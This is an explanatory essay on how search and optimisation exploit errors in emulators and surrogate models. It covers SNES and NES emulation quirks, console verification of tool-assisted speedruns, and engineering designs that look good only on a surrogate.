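### Speedy Gonzales and open bus

To read from memory, a processor sends an address on one set of wires and reads the value from another set, the data lines. If nothing is attached at that address, the data lines keep the last value they carried. This is called *open bus*. On the SNES, according to SNESdev Wiki's *Open bus*, the leftover value is usually the last byte of the instruction the processor just fetched. It fades after about two video frames, or a thirtieth of a second.

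In level 6-1 of *Speedy Gonzales*, the player has to hit a switch to finish the level. The game then repeatedly reads from an address with nothing attached, which returns whatever byte was last on the data wires, and does not continue until it gets a particular value. Because the processor is repeating the same few instructions, that byte is normally the same each time, and it is the wrong one. But the console also has a circuit that copies data to the picture chips between lines of the picture, using the same wires. Eventually one of these transfers happens immediately before the game's read and leaves the required value.

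An emulator gets past the switch only if it reproduces both the leftover value and the timing of the transfer. near.sh's *State of Emulation III* (2010) reports that every emulator locked up there until shortly before the report, and that players lost their progress. The waiting loop was a mistake by the game's programmers, but on the console it always ended. The testers of 2007 had missed a fault that anyone who played far enough would meet. Because the emulators all failed in the same way, their agreement was not evidence that they were accurate.

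Other games depend on open bus in simpler ways, and some tool-assisted speedruns do so on purpose. OSNews reports that certain barrels in *Donkey Kong Country 2* spin forever on ZSNES, which does not emulate open bus. In another emulator, Snes9x, the developers first fixed this by making the specific addresses return the values the game needed, without emulating open bus itself.

### Air Strike Patrol's missing shadow

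*Air Strike Patrol* briefly changes the screen brightness in the middle of several successive lines. On the console, this produces a see-through shadow beneath the player's plane. An emulator that draws each line all at once gives the whole line the same brightness, so the shadow disappears.

Nobody noticed that the plane's shadow was missing, because the game seemed to play well without it. When bsnes began drawing pixel by pixel, the shadow appeared. It showed where the plane's bombs would fall, so the game had been much harder without it. A lock-up is obvious to any tester, but a tester can recognise a missing shadow only by knowing the original game or comparing the emulator with a console. The claim of no known bugs therefore covered only errors that were obvious during play.

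### Uniracers and the forbidden write

The SNES keeps the positions of sprites, the movable figures in a game, in a small separate memory. Games were not supposed to write to this memory while the console was drawing, because the picture chips then control which address a write reaches. *Uniracers* writes to it during drawing anyway, and the game works only if the write lands at address 0x0218 (536 in decimal).

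Most emulators send the write to the address the game specified. In 2007 nobody knew how the console determined the address it actually used, so the bsnes developer had to choose one. Sending all such writes to 0x0218 would fix *Uniracers*, which would stay broken if they went to address 0, but neither choice was more accurate. After consulting supporters, the developer chose 0x0218 but continued to call it a hack.

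From then on, *Uniracers* ran properly, so it could no longer reveal the fault. A program that wrote at a different moment might still have gone wrong, but no other commercial game was known to write there during drawing. By 2010 bsnes's developer had found out what the console actually does, and the emulator no longer needed the fixed address.

All three games depend on quirks of the console. We can't tell from them how often such quirks cause failures, because nobody has counted the games that depend on a quirk and still ran correctly.

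### The cost of the last errors

According to near.sh, giving up a little speed at first makes many more games work, but each further gain in accuracy slows the emulator more and fixes fewer games. UltraHLE was at the fast extreme, and its only official release ran two games. At the other end, bsnes in 2007 needed a Core 2 processor, then a recent model, to run at full speed. The author expected that drawing pixel by pixel would raise the requirements about tenfold without fixing any games.

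Both forecasts were too pessimistic. The author finished the work in 2010, and it made bsnes about 40 per cent slower and brought back the shadow in *Air Strike Patrol*. Other improvements had much smaller effects. For example, the author spent two weeks testing how the processor responds to interrupts, which are signals that make it pause its current task to handle another. The result changed the timing by at most 0.0012 per cent.

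Such improvements hardly change the number of games that work. In 2020 bsnes's author could name only one game, *Air Strike Patrol*, that deliberately changed the picture in the middle of a line, out of a library then estimated at more than 3,500 titles. For most games bsnes still drew whole lines by default, because this was much faster and players could not see the difference. That is a sensible choice for someone who wants to play a typical game, but a poor one for someone who needs to know what an unfamiliar program will do on the console.

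### Programs written on an emulator

The SNES takes several steps to multiply or divide two numbers, and a program that reads the answer too early gets an unfinished result. Older emulators supplied the finished answer immediately. No known commercial game depended on the unfinished result, so playing commercial games could not reveal the error. According to near.sh, hobbyists who wrote new games on an emulator did run into it, because they could forget to wait for the answer and see nothing wrong until they tried the program on a console.

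Commercial games had to work on the console before they were sold, which eliminated any program that read the console's results before they were ready. When a hobbyist keeps changing a program until it works on an emulator, nothing eliminates programs that rely on the emulator's quirks. By 2019 there was enough old software that ran on emulators but not on real hardware that *State of Emulation V* (near.sh, 2019) came round to supporting it as a special case. An emulator with an excellent record on commercial games was therefore less reliable for programs developed on it.

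### Emulation in 2025 and 2026

According to the 2019 report, the best SNES emulation differed from a given console only slightly more than real consoles differed from one another. The least accurate part was still the emulation of the picture chips. These chips send their output straight to the television, so a program running on the console cannot read it back. Developers had to work out what happens inside the chips from games that looked wrong in the emulator.

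Such games can run correctly under many different guesses about the hardware. In *Full Throttle Racing*, some text scrolls in correctly only if the picture chips have copied one setting before cycle 40 of the line. Any earlier cycle works for that game, but a wrong guess might break another, and according to the near.sh essay, replaying the whole library after every change was impractical. The essay compares the problem to the equation 2x + y = 120, which many pairs of numbers satisfy. Similarly, two emulators could run every existing game correctly and still run a new one differently.

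The essay called for someone to trace the chips' circuits from detailed photographs, and *snes ppu docs*, an online collection of notes on the two chips, lists both tracings as complete. The December 2025 release of ares (2025), the successor to bsnes, also updated its SNES emulation. A May 2026 version imitates the console's automatic reading of the controllers more accurately, according to Retro Replay's *Ares Git Update (May 11, 2026)* (2026). The developer of bsnes had listed that feature as missing in 2010.

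### Tests aimed at the hardware

Developers can write small programs that each check one detail of the hardware, instead of waiting for a game to go wrong. 100thCoin's *AccuracyCoin* collects 136 such tests for the NES. One makes nine checks of open bus, including whether the processor can run instructions made of leftover values, which few ordinary games would do.

An emulator with a perfect score can still contain errors. Alyosha, who develops an NES emulator, improved it until it passed every test then in AccuracyCoin. But when he replayed the recorded inputs of a *Batman* speedrun on his console, the game went out of step with the emulator. After a long search, he traced the problem to pauses that occur at a certain point while the processor is jumping from one part of a program to another. The console accepts at least one type of interrupt only at the start of such a pause, while the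 emulator accepted it throughout. AccuracyCoin tests how jumps and interrupts interact, but this error appeared only when a pause fell on exactly the same cycle.

The suite keeps growing as people discover more behaviour. A later version of the emulator passed 140 of 141 tests, as Alyosha reports in *Posts for Alyosha*. His own console fails two, because Nintendo revised its chips over the years. He also found that open bus on a real NES is slightly noisy. Part of what happens in the game *Low G Man* depends on such a value, so the same button presses may not always lead to the same result, and no emulator could predict every run.

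### Comparing processors instruction by instruction

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared emulated and real processors on a much larger scale in *Automatically Locating ARM Instructions Deviation Between Real Devices and CPU Emulators*. They tested QEMU, a widely used emulator, against four devices with ARM processors, the type found in most phones. They generated the tests from ARM's machine-readable manual. For each part of an instruction, such as a register number, their program tried the largest and smallest values and some random ones. It then found values that would meet each condition in the manual and values that would not, and tested both.

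This produced 2,774,649 instruction streams, the study's term for single instructions with all their details filled in. The researchers ran each one on QEMU and on the devices that supported it, from the same starting state, and compared the results. Of these streams, 155,642 (5.6 per cent) behaved differently on QEMU than on at least one device. They involved 511 of the 1,070 instructions (47.8 per cent). An equal number of random bit patterns would have been a much weaker test, because most were not valid instructions and the rest covered only 51.4 per cent of the instruction set.

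The 47.8 per cent includes every instruction with at least one variant that differs, and the tests deliberately included borderline cases that ordinary software avoids. It therefore does not mean that QEMU gets half of a program's instructions wrong, nor is 5.6 per cent an estimate of the error rate in ordinary use.

Bugs in QEMU explain very few of the differences. Jiang and colleagues found four, which accounted for 586 streams, or 0.4 per cent of the inconsistent ones. One bug made QEMU try to carry out a variant of a common store instruction that, according to the manual, a processor should reject. Nearly all the other differences arose where the manual leaves the behaviour open. In 88.6 per cent of the inconsistent streams, the manual calls the result unpredictable and leaves it to each manufacturer, and in another 10.7 per cent it permits a choice of results.

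QEMU's results in those cases may be correct if it is meant to follow the manual, which can allow results other than the chip's. If it is meant to reproduce a particular chip, every difference is an error, and even an emulator that follows the manual perfectly will make such errors. Hostile programs can use a difference whether or not the manual allows it.

An earlier study, *Cardinal Pill Testing of System Virtual Machines* (Shi, Alwabel and Mirkovic, 2014), also found gaps in a manual. It compared physical computers with virtual machines, which are programs that imitate a whole computer. Its carefully designed tests found five times as many differences as an earlier method, with a fifteenth as many tests. Most of the differences arose because the virtual machines did not follow the processor's specification, but a significant number came from instructions whose effects Intel's manual did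 not fully define. The ARM study found a very different balance, so the share of differences due to gaps in a manual varies between systems.

Shi and colleagues could systematically list the departures from the specification, but not the differences due to gaps in the manual. Finding all of those differences would require either exhaustive testing or knowledge of how each chip works inside. A 32-bit instruction has about 4.3 billion possible bit patterns, which Jiang and colleagues considered too many to run even though they tested each instruction alone and from one starting state. Such a test would not catch the fault in *Speedy Gonzales*, where each instruction works correctly but the error depends on when a transfer happens between them.

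## Speedruns: glitches carried between emulator and console

A speedrun is an attempt to finish a game as fast as possible. Players try every odd jump, collision and menu that might save a fraction of a second, so together they carry out a long search for inputs with unusually good results. The maker of a *tool-assisted speedrun* works on an emulator and chooses the buttons for each frame, which usually lasts a sixtieth of a second. If a choice works badly, the maker goes back to a saved state and tries again. The Gold Split's *TAS 101* describes such runs as the theoretical limit for a game until somebody makes a new discovery.

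The number of retries gives a rough idea of the selection pressure. According to TASVideos, an online archive of tool-assisted runs, published runs average about 211,000 retries each. *Submission #10775* (itsPersonnal, THC98 and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2.2 million for a run of *Sonic Adventure 2* that lasts fifteen and a half minutes on the game's clock. Some makers also use programs that try inputs automatically. By 2026 an AI system had also shortened a run, which surprised the emulator developer Alyosha.

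The maker chooses every input by its result on the emulator. *Console verification* then tests those inputs on the original hardware, using a device that plugs into the controller ports and replays the recorded button presses. The run is verified if the game plays out as it did on the emulator. If the two diverge, speedrunners say that the run *desyncs*. Console verification is therefore a natural experiment on whether the emulator is accurate for inputs chosen with its help.

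It is also a severe test because the recorded inputs stay the same even when an enemy is in an unexpected place, whereas a person would react. An error of a single frame, which a person would never notice, can send the character into a pit.

### From button presses to a new program

The most extreme glitches allow *arbitrary code execution*, in which the player makes the console run instructions that are not part of the game. Masterjun's run of *Super Mario World*, published on TASVideos, uses this to reach the credits in under a minute.

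In this game Mario can ride Yoshi, a dinosaur that catches things with its tongue. When Yoshi eats a power-up, such as a mushroom, Mario gets its effect. The programmers accidentally marked an enemy called a chuck as a power-up. This is normally harmless because Yoshi's tongue passes through chucks.

Masterjun gets around that by touching a coin with Mario and with Yoshi's tongue at the same moment. The coin disappears, but the game still records the tongue as holding whatever occupies the coin's slot in memory. A chuck then appears in that slot, which puts it on the tongue, and Yoshi swallows it.

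The game now looks up the routine for the chuck's effect on Mario. No such routine exists, so the lookup gives a meaningless address, and the processor jumps to a place with no memory attached. It reads open bus, the value left over on the data lines, and runs that value as an instruction. The first leftover value is 01 (in hexadecimal, or base 16, like the other values below). That instruction reads from memory and leaves 17 on the lines, and instruction 17 uses the memory where the game stores recent button presses. Just before this, Masterjun had pressed X, and then A, X and L together. With those values in memory, the processor keeps running instructions until it reaches the addresses that give the current state of the controllers.

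From this point, the processor runs the button input as instructions. The run uses four controllers, each of which supplies sixteen bits, or two bytes. In one frame, Start and Up on the first controller produce the byte 18, while A, L and two signals that have no buttons on an ordinary controller produce the byte A9. The processor reads A9 18 as "load the value 18", and a later instruction copies that value to where the game stores its current mode. Other bytes make the processor wait for the next frame and then jump back, so that the next set of buttons supplies the next few instructions. After five frames, the credits begin.

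The programmers had planned for the tongue to hold an object or nothing, but not an empty slot. Holding an empty slot is a weird state in Dullien's sense, and what the game does from then on is not what they intended, although the processor still follows its ordinary rules.

An emulator gets the first half of this glitch right by running the game's code correctly, because the mistake is in the game. The second half also depends on the hardware, including what remains on the data lines. Both halves can carry over to a console. *Submission #4156* (Masterjun, 2014) describes a related run that a replay device performed on a real console at the charity event AGDQ 2014. The run reached the controller addresses by a different route, then used eight controllers to load new programs into the game. Masterjun planned it around the replay device's limit of three sets of inputs per frame, although the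 emulator would have accepted thirty.

A small change to the game can break such an exploit. According to a log on TASVideos, another *Super Mario World* run of this type worked on a console with version 1.0 of the game but failed at the exploit with version 1.1.

### The Super Mario Bros. crash

100thCoin, who also wrote the AccuracyCoin tests, wanted to run new code in *Super Mario Bros.* on the NES. That game gives the player little control over memory, so the run begins in *Super Mario Bros. 3*, where the player can write a program with rapid button presses. The player then swaps the cartridges without turning off the console. *Super Mario Bros.* clears most of the memory when it starts, but the program survives in a small region that the game doesn't clear.

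The remaining problem was to make the game jump to that program. According to 100thCoin's account on TASVideos, this is possible in a glitched world labelled N. Mario burns the disguise off an enemy dressed as the villain Bowser, and the object that appears writes a 4 to the memory location that determines whether the game sets up a level or continues normal play. That value sends the processor to address 53AE, where nothing is attached.

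The last byte the processor read was 53, the first half of that address, so it runs 53 as an instruction. The processor's documentation does not list this instruction, but it works. It reads a value from memory, halves it by shifting its bits one place to the right, and writes the result back. In this run the value comes from where the game stores the A and B buttons. The player is holding only B, so the value is 40.

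The processor then fetches its next instruction and again reads only what is on the data lines. The emulator, BizHawk, left the value from before the shift there, which was 40. Instruction 40 makes the processor return to an address stored in memory, which here led to the waiting program. The program moved Mario to the final level, and the run ended after 1 minute and 17 seconds.

On a real console the game crashed. The hardware leaves the shifted value, 20, on the lines, and the processor reads it as a jump instruction. It takes the destination from the next two bytes, which are also 20 because nothing else is on the lines. It therefore jumps to 2020, which is also open bus, and repeats the same jump forever.

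The testers needed several attempts to find this cause. Alyosha, who ran the first console tests, suspected that the replay device was dropping inputs during *Super Mario Bros. 3*. 100thCoin then made a version of *Super Mario Bros.* that displayed the address of a crash, and another member, Bigbass, ran it from a flash cartridge, a rewritable cartridge that can load many games. The result suggested that instruction 53 had never run. This was misleading because, although the console was real, the flash cartridge only approximated an original cartridge and had open-bus errors of its own.

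The solution was to put 80 in memory instead of 40. The console halved it to 40, returned to the waiting program and finished the run, which was now verified. The corrected inputs would fail on the old version of BizHawk, which would leave 80 on the lines.

BizHawk already emulated both open bus and the undocumented instruction. Its only mistake here was the value that the instruction left behind, which an ordinary game would have no reason to use. 100thCoin adjusted the run's inputs until they worked on BizHawk, which made the run depend on the error even though 100thCoin wasn't looking for one.

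The glitch itself was real, unlike the one in the *Seaquest* run, which no inputs can produce on a console. *Impossible TASes* describes a similar case in *Mega Man*. The game switches to a different section of its program and then records the switch. If an interrupt arrives between those two steps, the game later returns to the wrong section, and speedrunners can use the resulting glitch. An automated search with millions of attempts had found inputs that made the interrupt arrive between the two steps on the emulator FCEUX. On BizHawk, the same inputs caused the interrupt two instructions too early, and the glitch didn't occur. Alyosha then found different inputs that worked on both BizHawk and a third emulator, Mesen.

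### A platform that rises only on the Wii

In other cases, a route exists on the emulator but not on the original console. Nintendo sold the Nintendo 64 game *Super Mario 64* for its later Wii console, which ran it on an official emulator. Ukikipedia's *Wii VC Round-to-Zero* traces one of that emulator's errors to how it rounds numbers.

In the level Bowser in the Fire Sea, platforms move up and down in a 256-frame cycle. Each frame, the game calculates a platform's new height and rounds it to a less precise format. Near the platform's starting height of about −3065, the numbers in that format are 1/4096 of a unit apart. The Nintendo 64 rounds to the nearest of these numbers, while the Wii version rounds towards zero, which is upwards for a negative height.

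Each upward movement in the cycle has a matching downward movement of the same size. Suppose that size is 1,000.3 steps of 1/4096. With rounding to the nearest step, the platform rises 1,000 steps and later sinks 1,000, so the errors cancel. With rounding upwards, it rises 1,001 steps and sinks 1,000, and ends one step higher than it began. A cycle contains 127 such pairs and two frames without movement. The platform therefore gains 127/4096, or about 0.03 units, every eight and a half seconds, which adds up to about 13 units an hour. (Ukikipedia gives the same rate, but its explanation counts 254 steps per cycle, which would be twice as fast.)

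This matters to players who try to finish the game with as few jump-button presses as possible. One spot in this level had always required a jump. On the Wii, a player can wait about three days for the platform to rise high enough that they can get past that spot by bouncing off the lava, or eight days for an easier method. The platform rises more slowly as its height nears zero, because numbers there are packed more tightly and each rounding error is smaller.

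A player called xAndru! discovered the drift in May 2018 after leaving a Wii switched on overnight in that level. On 20 June, Emilia Blue completed the new route on a real Wii. Six days later, pannenkoek2012 made a tool-assisted version on a Nintendo 64 emulator modified to copy the rounding error. The Wii emulator Dolphin did not reproduce the drift at first, so it ran the game more like a Nintendo 64 than like a Wii. Its developers have since corrected this.

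A test that compared the two versions frame by frame would have found a difference of at most 1/4096 of a unit. After three days the difference is over 900 units, because every cycle adds an error in the same direction. Nobody normally plays a level for three days. Players didn't find the drift by searching for exploits either, although they quickly used it.

### Consoles that disagree with each other

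A run can fail verification on a real console even if the emulator was accurate, because an emulator normally starts from exactly the same state every time, while a console may not.

Some runs fail on a console because its memory contains unpredictable values when the power comes on. *Console De-Verified*, a collection of failed runs that Alyosha started, includes DrD2k9's run of a game that uses those values to generate its random events. The run worked on a console only after someone filled the memory with the right values from a different cartridge, a step needed before every attempt. DrD2k9 doubts that better emulation could solve this, since the memory can differ between consoles, and even on one console depending on the previous game.

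The contents of memory at start-up also explained why Alyosha's replay device had to send two extra blank inputs before a *Paperboy* run would work. Alyosha later found that the game ignores the first frame of controller input if memory starts out filled with ones, and behaves normally if it is filled with zeros.

FCEUX can reveal this dependence without a console, because it can fill the memory with random values at the start. In *Console Verification R & D*, a discussion Alyosha began, Bigbass reports that some runs that had always worked on the emulator failed unpredictably with this option on. In *Mickey Mousecapade*, for example, the enemies appeared in different places.

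The SNES has a further problem because its sound chip runs on a separate clock. According to The Gold Split's *Consoles Can Go Faster, Too?*, Nintendo's documentation gives a rate of 32,000 sound samples a second, but emulators use 32,040 so that all games work. When more than 100 owners tested their consoles, the average was 32,076. Some people took this as a sign that the consoles speed up with age. The Gold Split notes that there are too few old measurements to confirm this, and that the rate may vary from one console to another.

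The sound chip runs only about 0.1 per cent faster than emulators assume, which players can't notice. But games sometimes wait for the chip, and a slightly shorter wait can change whether the game misses a frame. On Alyosha's console, a run of *Battletoads in Battlemaniacs* always gets through the first level, gets through the second about half the time, and then fails at random points. Even an emulator that perfectly matched this console after one power-on could fail to match it after the next.

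Repeated attempts help to separate the two explanations. A *Super Mario Kart* run failed on the same track, in the same way, on two different SNES consoles, which points to a fault in the emulator or the replay device rather than a drifting clock. For games that depend on the clock, Alyosha is working on a device that would monitor the console's video signal and adjust the input timing to match.

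Some exploits rely on the parts of a console that vary. One route through *Castlevania III* uses a glitch that makes the game load pictures from memory the cartridge does not have. The result depends on open bus, which is noisy on a real NES, as in *Low G Man*. Alyosha got a run of this route to work by tuning the emulator to one console and cartridge, and warned that it might fail on others. People who attempt the route by hand also seem to get inconsistent results.

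### Verification rates

In 2025 Alyosha counted 502 console-verified runs among the current runs on TASVideos. The NES accounted for 302 of them, the Game Boy Advance for 74, the Game Boy and Game Boy Color for 49 each, the SNES for only 10, and the Nintendo 64 for only 4. By the end of the year the total was 516, roughly one in eight of the 4,275 current runs that TASVideos lists.

This is not a success rate, because nobody has tried most of the other runs on a console. An attempt requires a replay device and usually the right cartridge, and many older runs were made on emulators too inaccurate to be worth testing. For the NES, more than 200 of 696 current runs had been verified by the time the total for all consoles reached 300. Alyosha wrote at the start of 2024 that on this console it was "far more rare to see one fail than succeed", provided that the maker had used BizHawk's most accurate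 NES emulation. This is the best available estimate for recent runs, but it is an experienced tester's impression, not a count of attempts.

The low figure for the Nintendo 64 is mostly due to timing. When a picture takes too long to draw, many games discard one frame of input, so an emulator that misjudges the delay will discard the wrong one. *Super Mario 64* avoids this problem because it reads its controllers in an unusual way, so its successful runs are weak evidence of how well the same emulator would handle other games.

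Selection affects the figures in both directions. Short games by hobbyists are quick to verify and raise the total, and every published hobbyist run for the Game Boy Color had passed at one point. TASVideos also forbids techniques that work only because of emulator bugs, which keeps known failures out of the archive before anyone tests them. But *Console De-Verified* collects only failures, and the most spectacular examples are the best known.

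Testers also disagree about what counts as a success. EZGames69, in *Clarification on Console Verification flag requirements*, describes a run of *Super Mario Advance 4* that worked on a console after two changes. The testers removed about 500 frames in which the game creates its save file, because the time this takes varies between cartridges, and they added 10 frames at loading screens. EZGames69 would accept the run because the play was unchanged, but Alyosha would not, because the original recording did not work. In the NES test, a loading screen of the wrong length often makes no difference, because the replay device sends each input when the game reads the controller.

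Most of the recorded failures occurred outside glitches. Of the first eight detailed cases in *Console De-Verified*, two came from errors in converting the recordings for the replay device, two from differences in the console's state at power-on, and two from emulation faults that developers later fixed. One has no known cause, and only the remaining case, in *Wario Land II*, is recorded as breaking down during a glitch, when the game tried to read picture memory on the exact cycle in which the picture chip released it. The older log on TASVideos has more than sixty entries, and most of those failures occurred at an ordinary jump, fight or change of screen. In *Trojan*, for instance, the character defeated three enemies and was then killed by the fourth.

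These failures contradict the strong reading, that a model is wrong only about exploits, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that exploits fail more often than other inputs. A long run contains thousands of ordinary button presses and perhaps a few glitches, so timing errors have many more chances to disrupt ordinary play. Even that play differs from typical human play, because the run's maker has often timed it to get a lucky result from the emulator. Nobody seems to have published failure rates per attempt for glitches and for ordinary play of similar precision.

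Many glitches carry over between console and emulator. An emulator that runs a game's code faithfully also reproduces the game's bugs, even if the emulator's developers don't know about them. The more a glitch depends on exact timing or leftover values, the more of the console's behavior the emulator has to reproduce correctly.

A run can also work on the console but fail on the emulator. In one run of the Game Boy game *Daiku no Gen-san*, the character finished the level only on the console, because the emulator mistimed the drawing of figures at the edge of the screen. People normally find such cases only by luck, but an emulator developer in the same discussion pointed out that someone could deliberately write a run around a known hardware quirk that emulators lack.

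Failed runs have helped reveal what emulators still get wrong. *Astyanax* failed on the NES for years, until Alyosha emulated a known fault in a cartridge chip that sometimes makes the console miss an interrupt. Alyosha had overlooked a single frame in which the game's status bar was corrupted. Alyosha reports that failing runs directly prompted nearly all the hardware research that made Game Boy Advance verification reliable. That research took a lot of time but uncovered relatively few missing details, which were hard to predict.

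## Engineering design: optimising against surrogates and simulators

An engineer who searches a surrogate for good designs is in much the same position as someone making a tool-assisted speedrun, except that the surrogate usually approximates a slow simulation, which the engineer can run whenever she needs to.

### Fitting a surrogate and searching it

Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, designed frequency-selective surfaces, which are patterned metal sheets that let some radio frequencies through and block others. Each sheet repeats a square tile of 18 by 18 pixels, each either metal or empty. A symmetry rule leaves only 45 pixels free, but that still allows 2^45, or about 35 trillion, tiles. Simulating one tile in detail takes one to ten minutes. The researchers simulated 10,000 random tiles over about two months and trained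 a neural network on most of the results to predict how a tile transmits and reflects each frequency. Searching for a good tile then took 35 seconds with the network, compared with almost 24 minutes with a full solver.

Engineers can leave such a surrogate fixed or refit it during the search. A fixed surrogate needs no new simulations during the search, and engineers can reuse it for many design problems. But its errors go uncorrected, even when the search reaches a design that the surrogate overrates.

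Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions*, proposed a method that refits the surrogate after each new simulation. According to *Efficient Global Optimization (EGO)*, a page in the manual for the SMT software library, the method begins by simulating a set of designs and fitting a Gaussian process to the results. The model gives every untried design a prediction and a standard error, which is small near designs already simulated and larger elsewhere. The method then simulates the design with the highest *expected improvement*, adds the result to the data, refits the model and repeats.

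Expected improvement is the average amount by which a design would beat the best result so far, if a worse result counts as zero. Suppose the aim is low drag, the best simulated drag is f, and the surrogate predicts a drag of μ with a standard error of σ. With z = (f − μ)/σ, the expected improvement is

(f − μ) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. If the best drag so far is 100, a design with a prediction of 99 and a standard error of 1 has an expected improvement of 1.08. A design with a prediction of 102 and a standard error of 5 has an expected improvement of 1.15, so the method simulates that one first, even though the surrogate expects it to be worse than the current best.

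If the surrogate overrates a design, one simulation reveals the mistake and corrects the surrogate at and near that design. The search then moves on, which is why the method can favour uncertain designs. With a fixed surrogate, nobody discovers the mistake until the search is over, so uncertainty becomes a reason to avoid a design.

### The "optimization illusion"

Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HFORD*, describe how fixed surrogates fail in the design of inductors, the tiny metal coils on the chips in 5G phones and car radar. A search ends with a coil that the surrogate predicts will meet the target almost perfectly, but a full electromagnetic simulation shows that it misses by a wide margin. They call this an "optimization illusion" and note that it occurs even when the surrogate has good held-out accuracy. In one form, the predicted and simulated curves of the coil's efficiency against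 frequency have similar shapes, but the simulated peak is at the wrong frequency. The paper does not give a figure for the miss.

Song and colleagues say this happens because the search leaves the region covered by the training data, especially near the limits of what a coil can achieve. Engineers commonly choose training designs by spreading dimensions such as line width evenly over their allowed ranges, but most of the resulting coils perform similarly, and few come near the limits, where an optimiser searches.

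Song and colleagues therefore chose half of their training designs by searching for coils whose performance would differ as much as possible from any in the data, and ran the full simulation on each. Their method also simulates the final design and restarts or adjusts the search if that design fails. In one test, the method took about two minutes to design a coil with a quality factor (a measure of how little energy it wastes) of 27.5, while a conventional genetic algorithm took 29 hours and reached 24.9. Song and colleagues conclude that the method eliminates the illusion, but three designs are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

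### Predicted and simulated drag

In *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the gap for airfoils, the cross-sections of wings. They wanted to reduce an airfoil's average drag at six speeds, from 71 to 76 per cent of the speed of sound, without changing its lift. They trained their surrogate on simulations of 1,420 airfoils. On test data, its predictions of average drag were off by about 1 count, a drag coefficient of 0.0001.

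The researchers then ran an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the better designs, on the fixed surrogate for 50 rounds of 32 designs. They ran this search five times from each of three starting airfoils.

They also tried a search that penalises uncertainty. Its surrogate converts each airfoil into a range of slightly different internal descriptions and predicts the drag from 16 of them. A wide spread in these predictions indicates high uncertainty. The search minimises the upper end of the model's 90 per cent confidence interval instead of the predicted drag. It therefore ranks a design with a predicted drag of 100 and an upper end of 103 above one with a prediction of 98 and an upper end of 110.

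The table shows the average drag reduction, in counts, for the design that each search chose. The last column shows the result for the same algorithm using full simulations throughout.

| Starting airfoil | No penalty: predicted | No penalty: simulated | With penalty: predicted | With penalty: simulated | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 22.6 | 12.7 | 33.2 | 26.9 | 33.5 |
| A2 | 19.8 | 16.0 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 23.4 |
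| A3 | 92.9 | 65.4 | 91.6 | 87.5 | 91.5 |

Without the penalty, the surrogate's average error on the chosen designs was between 4.5 and 27.5 counts, or roughly five to thirty times its error on test data. Some of this may be due to hard starting points, since A3 started with unusually high drag. But the errors grew during the search, which suggests that selection (the optimizer's curse) was a major cause.

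The chosen airfoils were still better than the ones the search started from, but without the penalty the search achieved only 38 to 71 per cent of the gain from full simulation. With the penalty, it achieved 80 to 97 per cent. The predictions remained inaccurate even so. In A1 the average error fell only from 9.9 to 8.1 counts, still about eight times the error on test data. A penalty of this kind depends on the model's estimate of its uncertainty, which can also be wrong on unfamiliar designs.

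A1 started from an airfoil outside the range of the training data, yet its errors were smaller than those in A3. Yang and colleagues attribute this to an extra input. For every candidate airfoil, the surrogate receives the results of one real simulation at cruising speed, so it only has to predict how the drag changes at other speeds.

### One surrogate, several searches

The search method can matter as much as the surrogate. In the study of metal tiles, the network's average error on held-out tiles was between 0.02 and 0.03. Xue and colleagues counted a search as successful if it found a tile whose true transmission differed from the target by less than 0.1 on average. Most searches ended with a tile whose predicted transmission was within 0.05 of the target, so an error of the usual size would have left it well within the limit. But only 10 of 100 searches succeeded for a "band-stop" target,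 which blocks a range of frequencies, and none of 100 for a "band-pass" target, which lets a range through. When the search used the full solver instead of the network, the success rates were 79 and 100 per cent.

The researchers used particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidates moves through the possible designs. Each candidate moves towards both the best design it has found and the best design that any of them has found. If the network overrates one tile, that tile can attract the whole group until another tile scores higher.

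The researchers then removed the attraction to the group's best tile and kept the same network. Success rates rose from 10 to 28 per cent for band-stop and from 0 to 99 per cent for band-pass. After each search, they ran the full solver on the top-scoring tile from each of the 30 rounds and kept the best result. In the original search those 30 tiles were often the same overrated one, but the modified search produced a variety of tiles, at least one of which was usually good.

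The band-pass result is surprising because band-pass tiles were much more common in the training data. Xue and colleagues suggest that this made the network predict a band-pass response too often, even for strange tiles that have none. Having many good examples can therefore make false successes easier to find.

*Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization* (Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren, 2025) compares several ways of using one type of surrogate to solve an inverse problem, which means inferring a cause from its result. The task is to work out a porous material's permeability, or how easily fluid flows through each part of it, from the fluid's pressure throughout the material. The surrogate predicts the pressure from the permeability, so a search can adjust a guess at the permeability until the predicted pressure matches the known one. The table shows the relative error in the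 pressure (0.02 means 2 per cent) for materials whose permeability varies continuously and for materials whose permeability has only two possible values.

| Method | Continuous values | Two values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search from a random start | 0.876 | 0.052 |
| Gradient search from a generated guess | 0.134 | 0.013 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| Generated guess without a search | 0.037 | 0.035 |
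| Gradient search restricted by a generator | 0.023 | 0.011 |

A gradient search calculates how to change every part of the guess at once to improve the match. On continuous materials, it found inputs that satisfied the surrogate but were almost useless in reality. The largest error at any single point was 757 in the first row, compared with 0.236 in the last. Starting from a realistic guess helped, but the search still ended with a worse answer than the guess itself.

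The last method adds a second network, a generator that has learned to produce realistic materials. The search changes the generator's input instead of the material itself, so it can reach only materials that the generator can produce. The paper proves that the result is then worse than the best possible one by at most 2ε plus an allowance for materials that the generator cannot reproduce exactly, where ε is the surrogate's largest error on anything the generator can produce. Restricting the search therefore reduces the worst-case error without changing the surrogate.

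### Checkerboards in a hand-written simulator

These surrogates learned from examples, but a simulator that engineers write from the laws of physics can fail in the same way. *Topology optimisation* is a method of deciding where to put material in a part to make it as stiff as possible for its weight. The software divides the available space into small squares, called elements, and chooses which ones to fill. A simulator then calculates how far the part bends under load. The simplest simulators track only how each square's four corners move and assume that everything inside stretches smoothly between them.

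With these elements, optimisers often fill whole regions with a checkerboard of solid and empty squares. The solid squares touch only at their corners, which the simulator treats as firm joints. A real checkerboard would be useless because a single point can carry almost no load.

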